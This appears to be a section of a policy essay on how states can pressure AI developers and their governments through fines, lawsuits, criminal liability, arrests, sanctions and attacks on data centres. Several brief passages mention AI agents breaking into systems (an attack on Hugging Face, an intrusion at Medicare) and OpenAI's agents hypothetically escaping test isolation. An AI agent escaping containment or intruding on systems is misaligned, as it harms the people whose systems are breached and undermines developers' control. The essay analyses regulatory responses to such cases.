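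The EU's separate law on large online platforms, the Digital Services Act, has a longer record. By late 2026 the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. One was Elon Musk's social network X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025. The following July the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches, Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports. In another case, Meta avoided a fine by promising to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

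The US government nevertheless treated the fine on X as its own concern. It joined Musk's challenge to the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In the same month as the fine, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law, and four other Europeans from the United States. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) says that European regulators face intense American pressure to scale back enforcement.

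A government can also ban a type of product regardless of who supplies it. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). App stores and search engines let the Commission reach small developers that have no office in Europe.

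### Lawsuits

Civil liability makes a company pay its victims, and the sums can be much larger than regulators' fines. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a case in which most American states accused it of designing addictive features that harmed children. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm.

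The main legal dispute is whether a developer should pay for any harm its AI system causes or only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose the stricter rule if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in an industry that has not agreed on what reasonable care means. An EU directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software.

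Lawsuits also depend on victims who want to sue. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI after the July attack but formed a partnership with the company to repair the damage. If the victim is foreign, a judgment from its own courts may be hard to enforce where the developer keeps its assets.

### Criminal charges

Prosecutors struggle to fit an AI agent's conduct into existing criminal law. American law holds a company responsible for what its employees do in their jobs for its benefit, and English law holds it responsible for what its senior managers do. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a senior manager, and it has no guilty mind.

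Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes a new corporate offence. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the company developed and deployed it, even if only internally. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe takes this structure from a 2023 British law, which makes large organisations guilty of failing to prevent fraud by people acting for them unless they had reasonable procedures against it.

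Slabe considers treating the AI system as an employee, as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis suggests, so that the company would answer for the system's acts. He objects that this would make the company's precautions irrelevant and would still require a court to find a guilty state of mind. He also rejects criminal liability without any defence, because it would punish careful laboratories as well as reckless ones.

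The proposal has two advantages for a government worried about frontier AI. It covers internal use, which the American kill switch bill largely omits, and it makes the company prove that it took precautions, since the company has the evidence. But prosecutors could not use the offence until harm had occurred, and the threshold might exclude an intrusion like the one at Medicare. Australia, which plans a similar offence, could fine an American developer but could not easily supervise its laboratory in California.

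Charging individual officers is an older idea. In 1943 and 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers under food and drug law for violations they had not personally committed. An officer could avoid liability by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. In 2023 Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty alongside his company, resigned as chief executive and later served four months in prison. Trump pardoned him in 2025. No prosecutor appears to have charged a frontier AI developer or its officers over a break-in by an autonomous agent.

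### Arresting executives

A government can arrest an executive who travels to its territory, or ask another country to make the arrest. In December 2018 Canadian police detained Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Vancouver airport. The United States wanted to try her for fraud, alleging that she had misled a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. Meng spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver, until a deal with American prosecutors let her go home in September 2021. China released the two men the same day.

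Canada suffered most of the retaliation, although the charges were American. The arrest also produced no obvious change in how Huawei did business. A country asked to arrest a Chinese AI executive would have to consider what might happen to its own citizens in China.

The arrest of Pavel Durov, who founded and runs the messaging service Telegram, had a clearer effect. French police detained him near Paris in August 2024, and a judge placed him under formal investigation for complicity in crimes committed through the service. A month later Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules if it received valid legal requests. By its own count, it met 14 American requests for such data in the first nine months of 2024 and 900 over the whole year. This increase seems inconsistent with Durov's statement that little had changed in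 Telegram's policy.

Durov could change Telegram's conduct because he controlled the company, and his French citizenship made it easier to present his arrest as ordinary law enforcement. The chief executive of an AI company may have similar power over a training run. But arresting that person without a genuine criminal case would look like hostage-taking and could encourage other governments to detain visiting engineers.

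Executives can come under pressure without being arrested. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job in November 2026 during a scandal over the suspected chip smuggler Megaspeed. Nvidia's board reinstated him, saying that his return posed no risk to national security, and the company's shares rose more than 31 per cent.

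### Attacks on private data centres

In early March 2026, during the war the United States and Israel had begun against Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed two direct hits in the United Arab Emirates and damage in Bahrain from a drone that landed nearby, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Policy Press lists outages at three large banks in the Emirates, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem.

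Iranian state media called the Amazon data centres legitimate targets because the American military used AI systems hosted by Amazon, including Anthropic's Claude. But Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* finds no public evidence that any military was using these sites. An attacker must establish that a building is being used for military purposes before striking it, and must treat it as civilian if in doubt. A data centre does not become a lawful target just because a military model was once trained there.

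Lawyers disagree about how the law of war applies to attacks on buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective and do not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross says an attacker must weigh that damage. Cloud companies cannot easily avoid the problem, since they often run military and civilian work on the same machines.

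American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026). Iran then named 18 American technology companies as targets, and on 3 April an Iranian officer threatened OpenAI's planned campus in Abu Dhabi (The Next Web, 2026). *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that armies that rely on computers in neutral countries could draw those countries into a war.

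Iran's stated reasons for the strikes concerned military use, not the training of dangerous models, so the strikes do not show whether threats of sabotage would restrain an AI developer. They do show that attacking a private building does not avoid conflict with the host government, because bombing a data centre in the Emirates is a use of force against the Emirates, whoever owns the servers. Hickey and colleagues note that many investment treaties also oblige governments to protect foreign investments with due diligence, so a company might bring a claim against a host that failed to defend its data centre.

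### Companies and governments as targets

| | Company or executive | Host government |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Managers, who can stop a project immediately | Officials, who need legal powers and the will to use them |
| What it has to lose | Customers, chips, investment and, for executives, liberty | Trade, reputation and good relations, against the value of its AI industry |
| Legality | Usually lawful within the targeting state's own market and courts | Diplomacy and retorsion are lawful; countermeasures require a breach |
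| Risk of escalation | Low for most fines; high for arrests and for companies the host regards as vital | Higher from the start, because the government has to answer in public |
| Harm to bystanders | Users, employees and investors, sometimes a third country | Potentially everyone who pays a tariff or suffers under sanctions |

The main argument for targeting companies is that they control their own projects. The managers who decide also bear the punishment, so a company should stop when the expected punishment, *qP*, exceeds the cost of stopping, *C*. In the earlier example, with *q* at 0.5 and *P* at 100, the threat would give a company an incentive of 50 to stop. It gave a host government with strong control an incentive of only 30 to act, because the government's efforts might fail. Companies are the better target only if the threatening state can hurt them. The EU can, but a small country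 whose customers hardly matter to the developer usually cannot.

Targeting the government is better when the problem involves a whole industry. If one laboratory gives up a dangerous experiment, its rivals may continue the work and hire its staff, and only the state can bind them all. A company may also be unable to comply with foreign demands. China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry them out, and a ministry could order a laboratory to continue a military project.

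The usual objection to sanctioning companies is that it pushes them towards their governments. Two months after the United States added Zhipu to its Entity List, the company raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, and later from others in Zhuhai and Chengdu. State funds also helped replace SenseTime's American investors. Beijing was already promoting domestic AI, so it might have supported both companies anyway, but the restrictions left them with fewer alternatives to state money. They also gave Chinese laboratories a reason to buy Huawei's chips, over which Washington has less control.

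However, companies that depend on foreign suppliers or customers have given in to pressure. In April 2018 the United States banned its companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker that had broken a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE said it had stopped its main operations. To end the ban, it paid a billion dollars, put another 400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the US government. X, Meta and Telegram made smaller changes under lighter pressure.

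Both patterns depend on the company's alternatives. ZTE had no substitute for American parts, while Zhipu could turn to Chinese chips and Chinese money. The United States also offered ZTE relief in return for specific changes, whereas Zhipu's listing came with no comparable offer. American developers' need for foreign customers makes them more like ZTE than Zhipu, but their government is much more likely than most to retaliate on their behalf.

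### Using pressure on a company to move its government

ZTE got its settlement partly because Xi had asked Trump to help the company. Pressure on a company can therefore open negotiations with its host government, although that government may want something unrelated in return. Some governments respond by tightening their own rules, as Israel did after the United States blacklisted NSO Group.

Investigations work best when the host government takes part. American officials opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American and Singaporean officials together inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The Americans could not lawfully have inspected the site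 without Singapore's consent. Singapore had its own reason to help, because it risked losing easy access to American chips if it became known as a smuggling route.

A host state that cooperates can also require the same precautions of the company's competitors. If the Commission found that OpenAI's agents had escaped because of poor isolation during tests, it could fine OpenAI and require better isolation. The US government could require every American laboratory to isolate its tests, including tests of models that will never be sold in Europe.
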